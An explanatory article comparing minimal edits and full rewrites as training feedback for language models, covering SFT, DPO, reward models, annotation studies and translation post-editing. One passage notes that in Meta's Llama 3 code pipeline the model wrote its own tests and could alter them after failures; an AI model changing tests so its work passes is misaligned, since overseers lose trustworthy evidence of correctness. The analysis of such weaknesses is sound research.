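# Minimal Edits and Full Rewrites as Corrective Feedback for Language Models

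## Two ways to correct a model's answer

Corrective feedback for a language model is a better version of an answer the model has already given. A person or another model supplies it, and developers train the model on it so that later answers need less correcting. The corrector can change only the faulty words or write a good answer from scratch. Both methods can produce equally correct answers, but the training data differs because an edited answer shares most of its text with the original, while a rewrite may share almost none.

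### One wrong element

*Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a model for the three most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. The model answers oxygen, silicon and iron, but the third should be aluminium, and iron is fourth. The uncorrected answer is the draft, and the person or model that corrects it is the reviser. Here are three corrections a reviser might produce.

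| Version | Text | Word edits from the draft | Jaccard similarity to the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The three most abundant elements are oxygen, silicon and iron. | 0 | 1.00 |
| Minimal edit | The three most abundant elements are oxygen, silicon and aluminium. | 1 | 0.82 |
| Cumulative rewrite | By mass, the three commonest elements in the Earth's crust are oxygen, silicon and aluminium. | 9 | 0.41 |
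| Gold rewrite | Oxygen comes first, then silicon, then aluminium. | 9 | 0.14 |

A minimal edit changes only the parts of the draft that the reviser judges faulty, which can be more than one word. In the longer original of this example, the draft went on to describe what iron does, so the edit had to replace that sentence too. A cumulative rewrite also begins with the draft, but the reviser keeps applying edits until much of the wording is new. A gold rewrite is a good answer to the same prompt, written independently of the draft. Usage varies between papers. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) uses the term "cumulative rewrite" but lists such texts under "Full Rewrites", so readers may need to check whether a "full rewrite" began with the draft.

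The third column of the table gives the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. It is counted in words, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The cumulative rewrite takes nine edits: two insertions for "by mass", four for "in the Earth's crust", a substitution and a deletion to turn "most abundant" into "commonest", and one substitution to change iron to aluminium. The gold rewrite also takes nine, with six substitutions and three deletions that leave only the word "silicon" in place. Edit distance therefore cannot distinguish the two rewrites, although one reviser worked from the draft and the other never saw it.

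Jaccard similarity does separate them. It is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either, which gives 7/17 for the cumulative rewrite and 2/14 for the gold one. But it ignores word order. Listing the draft's elements as "iron, silicon and oxygen" leaves the Jaccard similarity at 1, while the edit distance is 2. Neither measure depends on meaning. Replacing iron with calcium leaves the answer wrong, yet it gives the same two numbers as replacing iron with aluminium.

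The size of an edit also depends on the unit counted. Changing "iron" to "aluminium" is one edit in words and eight in characters. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, counted characters for edit distance and tokens for Jaccard similarity, on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. Their revisions, which they describe as minimal, differed from the drafts by 1,108 characters on average, with a Jaccard similarity of 43%. Two separate answers from the same model differed by 1,258 characters, with a similarity of 39%. They call their lead on these measures wide, but it is modest over this alternative. An average change of 1,108 characters is also far larger than replacing one element with another, so a revision labelled minimal can be substantial.

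### Imitating a text

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\times\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\times\cdots\times\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

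Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is token number $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the model, and $\theta$ is the set of numbers that training adjusts. The answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give an answer with a probability of about 0.35, and an answer of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability. Training therefore uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

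Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given answers token by token. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of prompts with good answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the good answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers use the same loss in the first, general stage of training, except that here the prompt's tokens don't count toward it.

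Every token of the answer has equal weight in this sum. If each word in the crust example were one token, nine of the minimal edit's ten terms would be for words the draft already had right. The *HelpSteer3* project collected human edits of model answers and used SFT to train a model to produce the edited version from the draft and comments on it. In a substantial fraction of cases, the trained model returned the draft unchanged. *HelpSteer3* (2025) tentatively attributes this to human editors keeping most of a draft's tokens, so that copying the draft already achieves a low loss on most of the text.

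### Learning from preferences

A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). The mark gives the order of the two answers but not how good either of them is. To get from orderings to scores, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

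$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". If the two answers have equal scores, the chance that $y_w$ is preferred is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if $y_w$ scores one point higher and 95% if it scores three points higher. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the chance.

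A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number for the whole answer. They then train it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, averaged over the pairs, where $\phi$ is the reward model's adjustable numbers. A standard reward model would give the draft about the crust one score, which wouldn't show that the problem is in the last word.

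Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model to improve the language model. The goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first part is the average score of answers that the model writes. The second is a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. The objective includes this penalty because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on.

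The classic algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates at each token what score to expect from there on. PPO raises a token's probability if the result is better than expected and lowers it if the result is worse. Once the probability has moved by more than a set proportion in the intended direction, PPO stops moving it further that way for that batch, which prevents overly large updates. A widely used successor, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), drops the value function and compares each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same prompt. Lambert writes that preference training is now one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

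Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model and of the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: for any reward $r$, the model that best achieves the goal above is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

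$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over all possible answers. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss written entirely in terms of the model's own probabilities. It is easiest to read with a shorthand for how far training has raised an answer's log-probability, $g(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$:

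$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is now a dataset of preference pairs, and the other symbols mean what they did before. Each $g$ compares an answer's probability under the model in training with its probability under the reference model. The loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. It depends only on this relative change, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely.

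Training adjusts $\theta$ along the gradient of the loss, which for each pair is proportional to

$$\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $\hat r_w = \beta g(y_w)$ and $\hat r_l = \beta g(y_l)$ are the rewards implied by the model's own probabilities. The bracket pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down. The factor in front is large when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. When training starts, the model equals its reference, both implied rewards are zero, and the factor is one half for every pair, whether the two answers differ by a word or in every sentence. Any difference between an edit and a rewrite at that point has to come from the bracket.

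### Three uses of one correction

Any of these methods can use a draft and its correction as training data. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses the three main options. Developers can train the model to imitate the correction, using SFT. They can train it to prefer the correction to the draft, using DPO or a reward model. Or they can treat the amount of editing as a penalty, training a network to predict it from the prompt and draft, then using reinforcement learning to steer the model towards answers that need little editing.

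Imitation ignores the draft, so a minimal edit and a gold rewrite are both just target texts, and the loss doesn't depend on which one began as a repair. Using the amount of editing as a penalty discards the content of the correction and keeps only a number, which reflects the reviser's habits as well as the draft's faults. The answer about the crust has one wrong element, but its penalty is 1 if the reviser only swaps the word and 9 if the reviser also polishes the sentence. Averaging over many users evens out individual habits but not shared ones. A gold rewrite suits this method badly because its distance from the draft doesn't measure repair work.

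Only the preference pair keeps both the original answer and the corrected one. The choice between a minimal edit and a full rewrite has the most direct effect here, because the model learns only from the differences between the two answers.

### Four differences in one comparison

Comparisons of edits and rewrites usually mix four variables: how much text changes, whether the reviser started from the draft, how good the result is, and who wrote it. Most experiments vary several of these at once.

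Corrections differ most obviously in how much of the model's answer they change, but few studies vary this amount in steps. *Projected Distillation* (2026) does, using a minimal edit, two larger rewrites and a gold answer as training targets. As the size of the change increased, a measure of how far the correction adds to the model's answer, as opposed to replacing it, fell from 2.46 for the minimal edit to 1.33 and 0.99 for the larger rewrites and 0.13 for the gold answer. Two corrections of equal size may therefore still differ in how far they add to the answer or replace it.

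Whether the reviser starts from the draft is a separate matter, as the two nine-edit rewrites of the crust answer show. A reviser who does tends to inherit the draft's order and framing, and perhaps an error nobody noticed. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues controlled for who wrote the better answer by having GPT-4-turbo revise a weaker model's drafts in one dataset and answer the same prompts without seeing the drafts in another. The answers written without the drafts shared less text with them. Jaccard similarity was 24%, compared with 43% for the revisions, and edit distance was 1,607 characters, compared with 1,108. This difference is hard to avoid, because someone who has not seen a draft will rarely write something close to it by chance.

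Two edits of the same size to the same draft can differ in quality, as when one reviser replaces iron with calcium and another replaces it with aluminium. Quality can also vary with the amount of change. In grammar correction, where the text to correct is a written sentence and not a model's draft, *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's corrections won 69.6% of their comparisons in a rewriting style and 53.8% in a minimal-edit style, counting only unanimous verdicts from three language-model judges. Across all the systems in the same data, however, rewrites and minimal edits won almost equally often when compared with each other, 601 pairs against 560. GPT-4o's advantage may therefore come from its particular rewrites, or from the opponents they happened to face, more than from rewriting in general. Expert edits don't guarantee a good training signal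 either. Using partly synthetic data modelled on clinicians' edits of medical notes, *Actionable Feedback* (2026) found that training on all the edits unfiltered could make a model's output worse.

A stronger model or a human expert also brings knowledge, vocabulary and a typical length to a correction. A model trained on the result may improve by learning these, whether the correction is a minimal edit or a full rewrite. Xu and colleagues compared edited pairs with ordinary ones. The better answer in the edited pairs came from a different writer, was revised from the rejected answer and stayed closer to it, so their result cannot show which of these changes mattered.

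## How corrections are collected and what they cost

Corrections come from paid annotators, professional writers, users and other models. They see different material and follow different instructions, which affects how much they change and which faults they leave uncorrected.

### Annotators who write and annotators who repair

Writing a gold rewrite from the prompt alone takes a lot of work, and large developers have used this method sparingly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training those models, lists only "small amounts" of human-curated data among the sources for supervised fine-tuning. Models generated most of the answers. A model typically produced 10 to 30 attempts per prompt, and a reward model picked the best.

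Meta's annotators compared answers from two different models, chose the better one and rated how much better it was on a four-level scale. They could then improve the chosen answer by editing it directly or by telling the model what to change. For some prompts, this produced three ranked answers, with the edited answer first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Meta trained its reward model on all three together. The edited answer shares much of its text with the chosen answer but wasn't derived from the rejected one, which came from another model, so one edit provided both a comparison between closely related texts and one between less closely related texts. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think Meta's process aimed more to widen the gap in quality than to keep the texts similar.

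NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* project split the work between two groups. The first group wrote comments of two to ten sentences on each draft. Each comment began with a fixed rating, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Three to five people commented on each draft, and the project kept the three whose ratings agreed most, because outliers tended to be mistaken. The second group edited the draft to address the comments and wrote a summary of the changes. The dataset has 14,461 edited answers on general, scientific, coding and multilingual tasks. Edits to code added 782 characters on average, probably because editors wrote explanations and handled unusual cases. In the other three areas, the average length changed by less than 100 characters.

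Many of the early editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. In one example, the draft explained destination weddings in eight numbered points, and a commenter objected that the point about "unique experiences" was generic. A good edit deleted only that point. A bad edit also deleted the point about local economies and added material on vendor prices and marriage law. NVIDIA's researchers looked into such disagreements and found that the commenters were right much more often than the editors. They suspect the incentives were to blame, because an editor who admits that a draft has a serious fault then has to fix it, while a commenter does not. Bad edits also shortened drafts by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by 33, and deleting is easier than writing. Individual edits varied widely, with standard deviations above 700 characters.

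NVIDIA paired good edits with the bad edits or unchanged copies of the same drafts, and trained a reward model to tell them apart. After imitation alone, the editing model had returned drafts unchanged about 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning with this reward model stopped it from doing so.

The comments seem to matter most on hard tasks. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, answers scored 85.0 before editing, 86.4 after editing by a model trained with comments, and 84.5 after editing by a model trained without them. The margins of error overlap, and on an easier benchmark the model trained without comments did better.

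### Professional writers

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, paid 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to edit prose written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The resulting corpus, LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished), has 1,057 paragraphs of about 200 words and 8,035 edits, roughly eight per paragraph. Most of the paragraphs are literary fiction, and the rest are travel writing, food writing, personal essays and advice.

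Each writer saw a writing instruction and a model's paragraph. They could select any stretch of text, rewrite or delete it, and label the fault with one of seven categories. They could make any number of edits and were asked to improve the text as they saw fit. The categories came from an earlier round in which eight writers labelled faults in their own words. Awkward word choice and phrasing accounted for 28% of edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The rest dealt with purple prose, lack of specific detail and inconsistent tense. A batch of 25 paragraphs took about three hours and paid $100, or about seven minutes and $4 per paragraph.

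Even trained writers disagreed about what to fix. Three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, averaging 9.4, 6.3 and 6.0 edits per paragraph. The overlap between the passages they selected was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and it fell to 0.23 when the categories they assigned to their edits also had to match. Two writers deleted or replaced the same phrase about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but one called it a cliché and the other redundant. An edit therefore partly reflects the writer's taste, even when it is labeled.

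Twelve of the writers later ranked the original, a writer's edit and a model's edit of each of 200 paragraphs, without knowing which was which. Nobody judged a paragraph they had worked on before. The writer's edit came first in 65% of rankings, and the original came last in 60%. The model's edits came in between, with an average rank of 1.99 whether the model found the faults itself or worked on passages a writer had picked out. These models had more trouble writing a good replacement than finding what to replace. The judges had all learned the same list of faults, so they may have valued removing those faults more than other readers would.

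### A reward model built on the edits

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used a version of the corpus with 1,282 pairs of original and edited paragraphs to train reward models for writing quality. The best model learned both to pick the edited paragraph and to predict the score from 1 to 10 writers had given each version. It agreed with human judgments 74.3% of the time on a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons from five datasets, while GPT-4o, which was not trained on the edits, agreed 40.9% of the time.

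The 74.3% is a plain average of five very different results:

| What the dataset compares | Reward model | AI-text detector |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing with AI writing | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Longer texts by humans and AI | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| Versions of LAMP paragraphs | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Two texts by humans | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| Two chatbot answers, judged by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% |

The second column of figures is for a commercial detector that estimates only whether AI wrote a text. It matches the reward model on the first dataset, where recognising AI prose is enough. The reward model does better when humans wrote both texts, so it must have learned something else as well. But that result is fragile, because some of the other models trained on the same edits scored below 40% on the human pairs. On ordinary chatbot answers, the best model did no better than chance, which suggests that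 models learn little from edits of literary prose about what the public wants from a chatbot.

The reward model was sensitive to small changes. When Chakrabarty and colleagues applied a writer's edits one at a time, the median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit, although the model was trained only on untouched and fully edited paragraphs. In a separate test with nine professional writers, its scores matched the writers' preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its two scores were more than a point apart.

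### Users and models as revisers

Users fix a model's email or report because they need the text. They decide what to change and stop when the text is good enough for their purpose. These corrections cost the developer little, since users would have made them anyway. But users have information that the model doesn't have. If a user changes the date of a meeting in a drafted email, the model may have made a mistake or the meeting may have moved, and the edit looks the same either way. Some experiments replace real users with simulated ones that make full or partial edits.

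Models revise faster than people and follow whatever instruction they receive. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo a prompt and a smaller model's draft, and told it to make the draft clearer, more correct and more engaging. One draft assessed a table of five restaurants and gave the number in Paris as two in one place and three in another. The revision corrected the two to three and kept the draft's outline and verdict, but it also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital and dropped the closing question. Only the number was a factual error. The instruction to be engaging may explain some of the other changes, and may be one reason the revisions in that dataset changed so much of the drafts.

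A model that hasn't been trained as an editor can leave other artifacts in its edits. In *HelpSteer3*, a general-purpose model editing its own answers sometimes opened with "Here's the edited response:" or offered several alternatives. When it also wrote the comments, its answers grew from about 2,200 characters to 3,587. Pairs made this way would differ in length and opening words as well as in quality.

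Code is easier to revise automatically because a program can check the result. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the model received a programming problem, its own faulty solution and the error messages from automatic checks, and tried again. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision, and Meta kept only the conversations that ended with every check passed. But the model had also written the tests, and after a failure it could change either the code or the tests. A pass was therefore better evidence that the code and the tests agreed than that the code did what the problem asked.

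### How much time a draft saves

Translators have corrected machine translations for decades, a task known as post-editing. A post-editor sees the machine's draft next to the source text. Researchers have timed post-editors against translators who start from scratch with only the source text.

Post-editing, or correcting a machine translation, used to save translators little time, if any. *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019) cites a 1994 study by Krings in which post-editing cut translation time by 7% when done on paper but raised it by 20% when done on a computer. Machine translations have improved since then. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) cites an experiment on a chapter of a novel, in which post-editing a neural network's translation raised productivity by 36%, enough to cut an hour's work to about 44 minutes.

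The best-controlled comparison is *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022), in which 18 professionals translated 112 short English documents into Arabic, Dutch, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian or Vietnamese, with three translators for each language. In each language, one translator worked on a given document from scratch, another corrected a draft from Google Translate, and the third corrected a draft from mBART-50, an open model. Translators switched tasks from one document to the next, so a fast translator or an easy document couldn't favour one method. Correcting a draft was consistently faster than translating from scratch, but the time saved varied widely with the language and the translation system. The experiment didn't assess the quality of the finished translations, so it doesn't show whether the corrected drafts were as good as those written from scratch.

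A draft that needs fewer changes doesn't always save more time. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) tested over 30 professionals translating from English to Czech and found that better systems led to fewer changes, but that the link with editing time was not straightforward. Sarti and colleagues add that post-editing in that experiment was about as fast as translating from scratch. One explanation is that translators spend most of their effort reading and deciding. In an earlier experiment cited in *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction*, post-editing cut time at the keyboard by 70% but time spent pausing by only 31%. This is a problem for training methods that penalize the amount of editing, because a one-word correction may have taken minutes of checking.

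These savings may not apply to chatbot answers. A translator has a source text that determines what the translation should say, but someone correcting an answer may have to research the subject first. A good draft could therefore save more time than it does in translation, though a plausible but wrong draft could also waste more time.

### Correcting errors or only marking them

Annotators can work faster if they mark the wrong words without replacing them. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) compared the two methods with ten annotators, mostly translation students, who worked on English-to-German machine translations of TED talks. Each person corrected 100 sentences, marked errors in another 100, and chose between the methods for 100 more. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking its errors.

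Kreutzer and colleagues then used about 1,000 sentences of each kind to train the translation model further. With corrections, the model learned to imitate the corrected sentence. With markings, it learned to make unmarked words more likely and marked words less likely.

| Measure | Corrections | Markings |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and keystrokes per character | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Sentences the annotator left untouched | 0.3% | 26.2% |
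| Agreement between annotators (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| BLEU after training (23.9 before) | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| METEOR after training (42.7 before) | 44.7 | 44.2 |
| Translations judged at least as good as before training | 65.2% | 64.0% |

BLEU and METEOR both measure how closely a translation matches a human reference, and higher scores are better. Markings and corrections gave nearly equal gains, but markings took less effort. A fifth of the corrections, which took about as much effort as all the markings, raised BLEU only to 24.1. By the paper's own measurements, markings took about a fifth of the time and a twentieth of the clicks and keystrokes that corrections did, so its conclusion that they need "several orders of magnitude" less effort is overstated.

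Annotators found nothing to mark in over a quarter of the sentences, but they changed almost every sentence when they could correct it. Some of those changes were to translations that were already accurate and fluent, so even a small edit can include changes that fix nothing.

It is less clear that the model learned from the location of the errors. Human markings did better than random ones, which reached a BLEU of 24.1. But when Kreutzer and colleagues reduced each correction to a single number, the share of words changed in the sentence, the model scored the same as it did with the full corrections. Some of the improvement probably came from practice on TED talks, since the model had previously trained on other kinds of text.

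Annotators also can't use markings to show that a word is missing or that words are in the wrong order. When they could choose between marking and correcting, they marked 62% of sentences, and they most often described switching to correction when something needed to be inserted or moved.

### Anchoring on the draft

Anchoring is the tendency of revisers to keep a draft's structure and some of its errors. In Kreutzer and colleagues' experiment, a speaker mentioned the software cadnano, which the machine turned into "Caboano", and the annotator left the error in place. Another speaker said "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", meaning the ocean as it is now. The machine's version applied "today" to the looking instead. The annotator reworded the sentence but kept that reading, so in the corrected version the speaker studied the ocean daily. Both errors were in fluent sentences, so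 the annotator had little reason to question them.

Omissions are even easier to miss, because nothing on the page looks wrong. A reviser can notice that an answer about a medicine leaves out a dangerous interaction only by setting the draft aside and working out what a complete answer would contain. Someone writing a new answer has to do this anyway, and if they leave something out, it won't be because the draft did.

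Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, measured how machine drafts affect post-edited translations across three datasets and five translation directions. One measure was lexical variety, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. Post-edited translations had less variety than translations from scratch in all six comparisons, by 1.2% to 4.8%, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The raw machine output had even less variety in every comparison, so post-editors evidently restored some of it but not all. In most cases, post-edited translations were also closer in length to the source text than translations from scratch were.

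Some of these comparisons are uneven. In one dataset, professionals did the post-editing while volunteers translated from scratch, and in another, the human translators worked from a different source language. The remaining dataset, of Chinese news translated into English by professionals, has neither problem and shows the largest loss of variety.

Anchoring isn't always harmful. Toral cites several studies in which post-edited translations had no more errors than translations from scratch, and sometimes fewer. Readers in the studies he reviews were split over which they preferred. A sound draft can supply correct terms and a sensible order that a hurried author might not find. In training, the problem is faults that survive the edit. If the draft and the correction both omit a warning, a model trained to compare them can't learn from the pair to include it, and a model trained to imitate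 the correction learns to leave it out.

Chakrabarty and colleagues classed 74% of the LAMP writers' edits as replacements, 18% as deletions and 8% as insertions. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but the writers also found much of the prose overwritten, so there may have been more to cut than to add.

### When a draft is too poor to edit

Editing is worthwhile when reading the draft, finding its faults and fixing them takes less work than writing a new answer. No study here gives a general cut-off, but *HelpSteer3* sent a draft for editing only if most commenters had rated it between the two ends of the scale. It excluded "perfectly helpful" drafts because they left nothing to improve, and "not helpful" ones because they needed a complete rewrite. It makes sense for commenters to decide this, since editors have a reason to overlook faults that would take a lot of work to fix.

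The number of faults in a draft is only a rough guide to whether it should be edited or rewritten. LAMP paragraphs that writers rated 2 out of 10 received 10.2 edits on average, and those rated 10 received 2.4, but even the worst could be edited because their faults were mostly in particular phrases and sentences. A draft based on a misunderstanding of the question may have no faulty sentences and still need replacing. Correcting it sentence by sentence would amount to a rewrite, but would take longer than a gold rewrite and might keep part of the misunderstanding.

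Leaving out the worst drafts also biases the data. HelpSteer3 has no edits of answers that most commenters found unhelpful, and Meta's annotators edited only the better of two answers. Training on such edits can show a model how to improve fair answers but helps little with its worst ones. For those, developers need gold rewrites or some other source of good answers.

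## What a pair of texts tells the model to change

A gold rewrite that corrects one fact can also change the word order, the length and the tone. A model can't learn from that pair of texts alone which change made the answer better. The main argument for minimal edits is that they change little besides the fault.

### Three parts of a difference

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, made this argument about models that describe images. They split the difference between a better answer and a worse one into three parts:

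$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the preferred behaviour, such as mentioning only what is in the image. $Y_s$ is shallow bias, meaning features that tend to accompany the better answers but aren't why people prefer them, such as frequent use of certain words. $Y_n$ is random variation in how the same thing is worded.

In the crust example, the draft is "The three most abundant elements are oxygen, silicon and iron", and the gold rewrite is "Oxygen comes first, then silicon, then aluminium". Naming aluminium instead of iron is the preferred behaviour. The phrase "comes first, then" is random variation if another writer would have worded it differently. But if the writer always keeps gold rewrites short, brevity becomes a shallow bias, because it predicts the better answer across the whole dataset.

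Random variation points in a different direction in each pair, so it averages out, and its cost is that the model needs more pairs. Shallow bias points the same way every time, and more pairs from the same source don't remove it. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, show why for a simplified model that scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. The gap in reward that DPO gives the two answers in a pair is then

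$$\beta\,\big(\tilde\theta_c^\top \Delta\phi_c + \tilde\theta_s^\top \Delta\phi_s\big)$$

$\Delta\phi_c$ is how far the answers differ in the features that people's preference depends on, and $\Delta\phi_s$ is how far they differ in all other features, which Moya and colleagues call spurious. $\tilde\theta_c$ and $\tilde\theta_s$ are the weights that training has added to these two groups of features. DPO can lower its loss through either term. The model comes to rely on spurious features if the chosen answers have more of them on average, or if the spurious features are correlated with the features that matter.

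An ideal minimal edit would make $\Delta\phi_s$ zero. Moya and colleagues instead add "ties" to the data, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in spurious features, and randomly mark one answer in each pair as better.

Yu and colleagues say that correcting segments of an answer excludes both shallow bias and random variation. That is true of the text the reviser leaves alone, but the replacements can still be biased. If a reviser always replaces flat statements with hedged ones, the better answer in every pair is the more hedged one, and the model has few other differences to learn from.

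### The same split in the DPO loss

Writing out the DPO loss token by token shows what an edit removes from it. Suppose the two answers share a prefix $a$ and a suffix $s$ and differ only in the tokens between them, $m_w$ in the chosen answer and $m_l$ in the rejected one. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) worked through this case for computer programs in *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation*. In their example, two 17-line programs differ only in line 16, which computes an area correctly in one program and incorrectly in the other.

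An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the quantity $g$, which measures how far training has raised it, is also a sum. If $g(b \mid c)$ is the part that belongs to the tokens $b$ when they follow the text $c$, then

$$g(y_w)-g(y_l)=\underbrace{g(a\mid x)-g(a\mid x)}_{\text{prefix: zero}}+\underbrace{g(m_w\mid x,a)-g(m_l\mid x,a)}_{\text{changed tokens}}+\underbrace{g(s\mid x,a,m_w)-g(s\mid x,a,m_l)}_{\text{suffix}}$$

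The prefix terms and their gradients cancel exactly because the same tokens follow the same text in both answers, so training neither rewards nor penalises the prefix. The changed tokens are two continuations of the same text, and the model selects between such continuations when it writes an answer.

The suffix terms don't cancel, because the same tokens follow different text in each version and the model gives them different probabilities. The loss falls when the model makes a correct suffix less likely after an error, which can do harm. If an edit changes several places, only the terms for the text before the first change cancel, and all the unchanged text after it behaves like a suffix.

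Ren and colleagues tested this on a small coding model. Trained with a loss on the changed tokens and the suffix, the model solved 8.2% of LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. Adding the prefix terms made little difference (8.1%), as expected from the algebra. With a loss on the changed tokens alone, the model solved 10.8%.

In the crust example, the changed word comes last, so the suffix is only a full stop, which is almost certain after either element. Suppose that after "silicon and" the model gives iron a probability of 0.6 and aluminium 0.2, and training moves both to 0.4. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin, which is the quantity inside the sigmoid, is

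$$0.1\times\left(\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2}-\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)=0.1\times(0.693+0.405)\approx 0.11$$

The first nine words contribute nothing. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.640 entirely because of the choice between two words. The factor that multiplies the gradient drops only from 0.50 to 0.47, so training updates remain almost as strong as before, even though the two words are now equally likely.

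The gold rewrite starts with "Oxygen" and the draft starts with "The", so they share no prefix. "Silicon" appears in both, but after different text, so its terms don't cancel. Training raises the probability of all seven words of the rewrite and lowers that of all ten words of the draft, including the two elements the draft got right.

The model can also lower this loss without correcting the error. If it triples the probability of opening with "Oxygen", from 0.1 to 0.3, and nothing else in either answer changes, the margin is again $0.1\times\ln 3\approx 0.11$. The model could still write "Oxygen comes first, then silicon, then iron".

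Ordinary preference pairs have the same problem, since they usually consist of two separately written answers. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows the reward a DPO-trained model gave each token in one such pair, from a task of sorting five numbers in descending order. The rewards were nearly uniform, although a few of the wrong numbers got lower ones.

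In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) tried a remedy that needs no new data. Before training, they compared the gradient of each rejected token with the gradients of chosen answers to estimate whether penalising the token would undo something the model should learn. They then weakened the penalty on tokens where this seemed likely. Across 11 benchmarks, a seven-billion-parameter model scored an average of 0.97 points higher than with plain DPO. But their formula keeps every penalty weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so it also weakens the penalty on the whole rejected answer, which could explain part of the gain.

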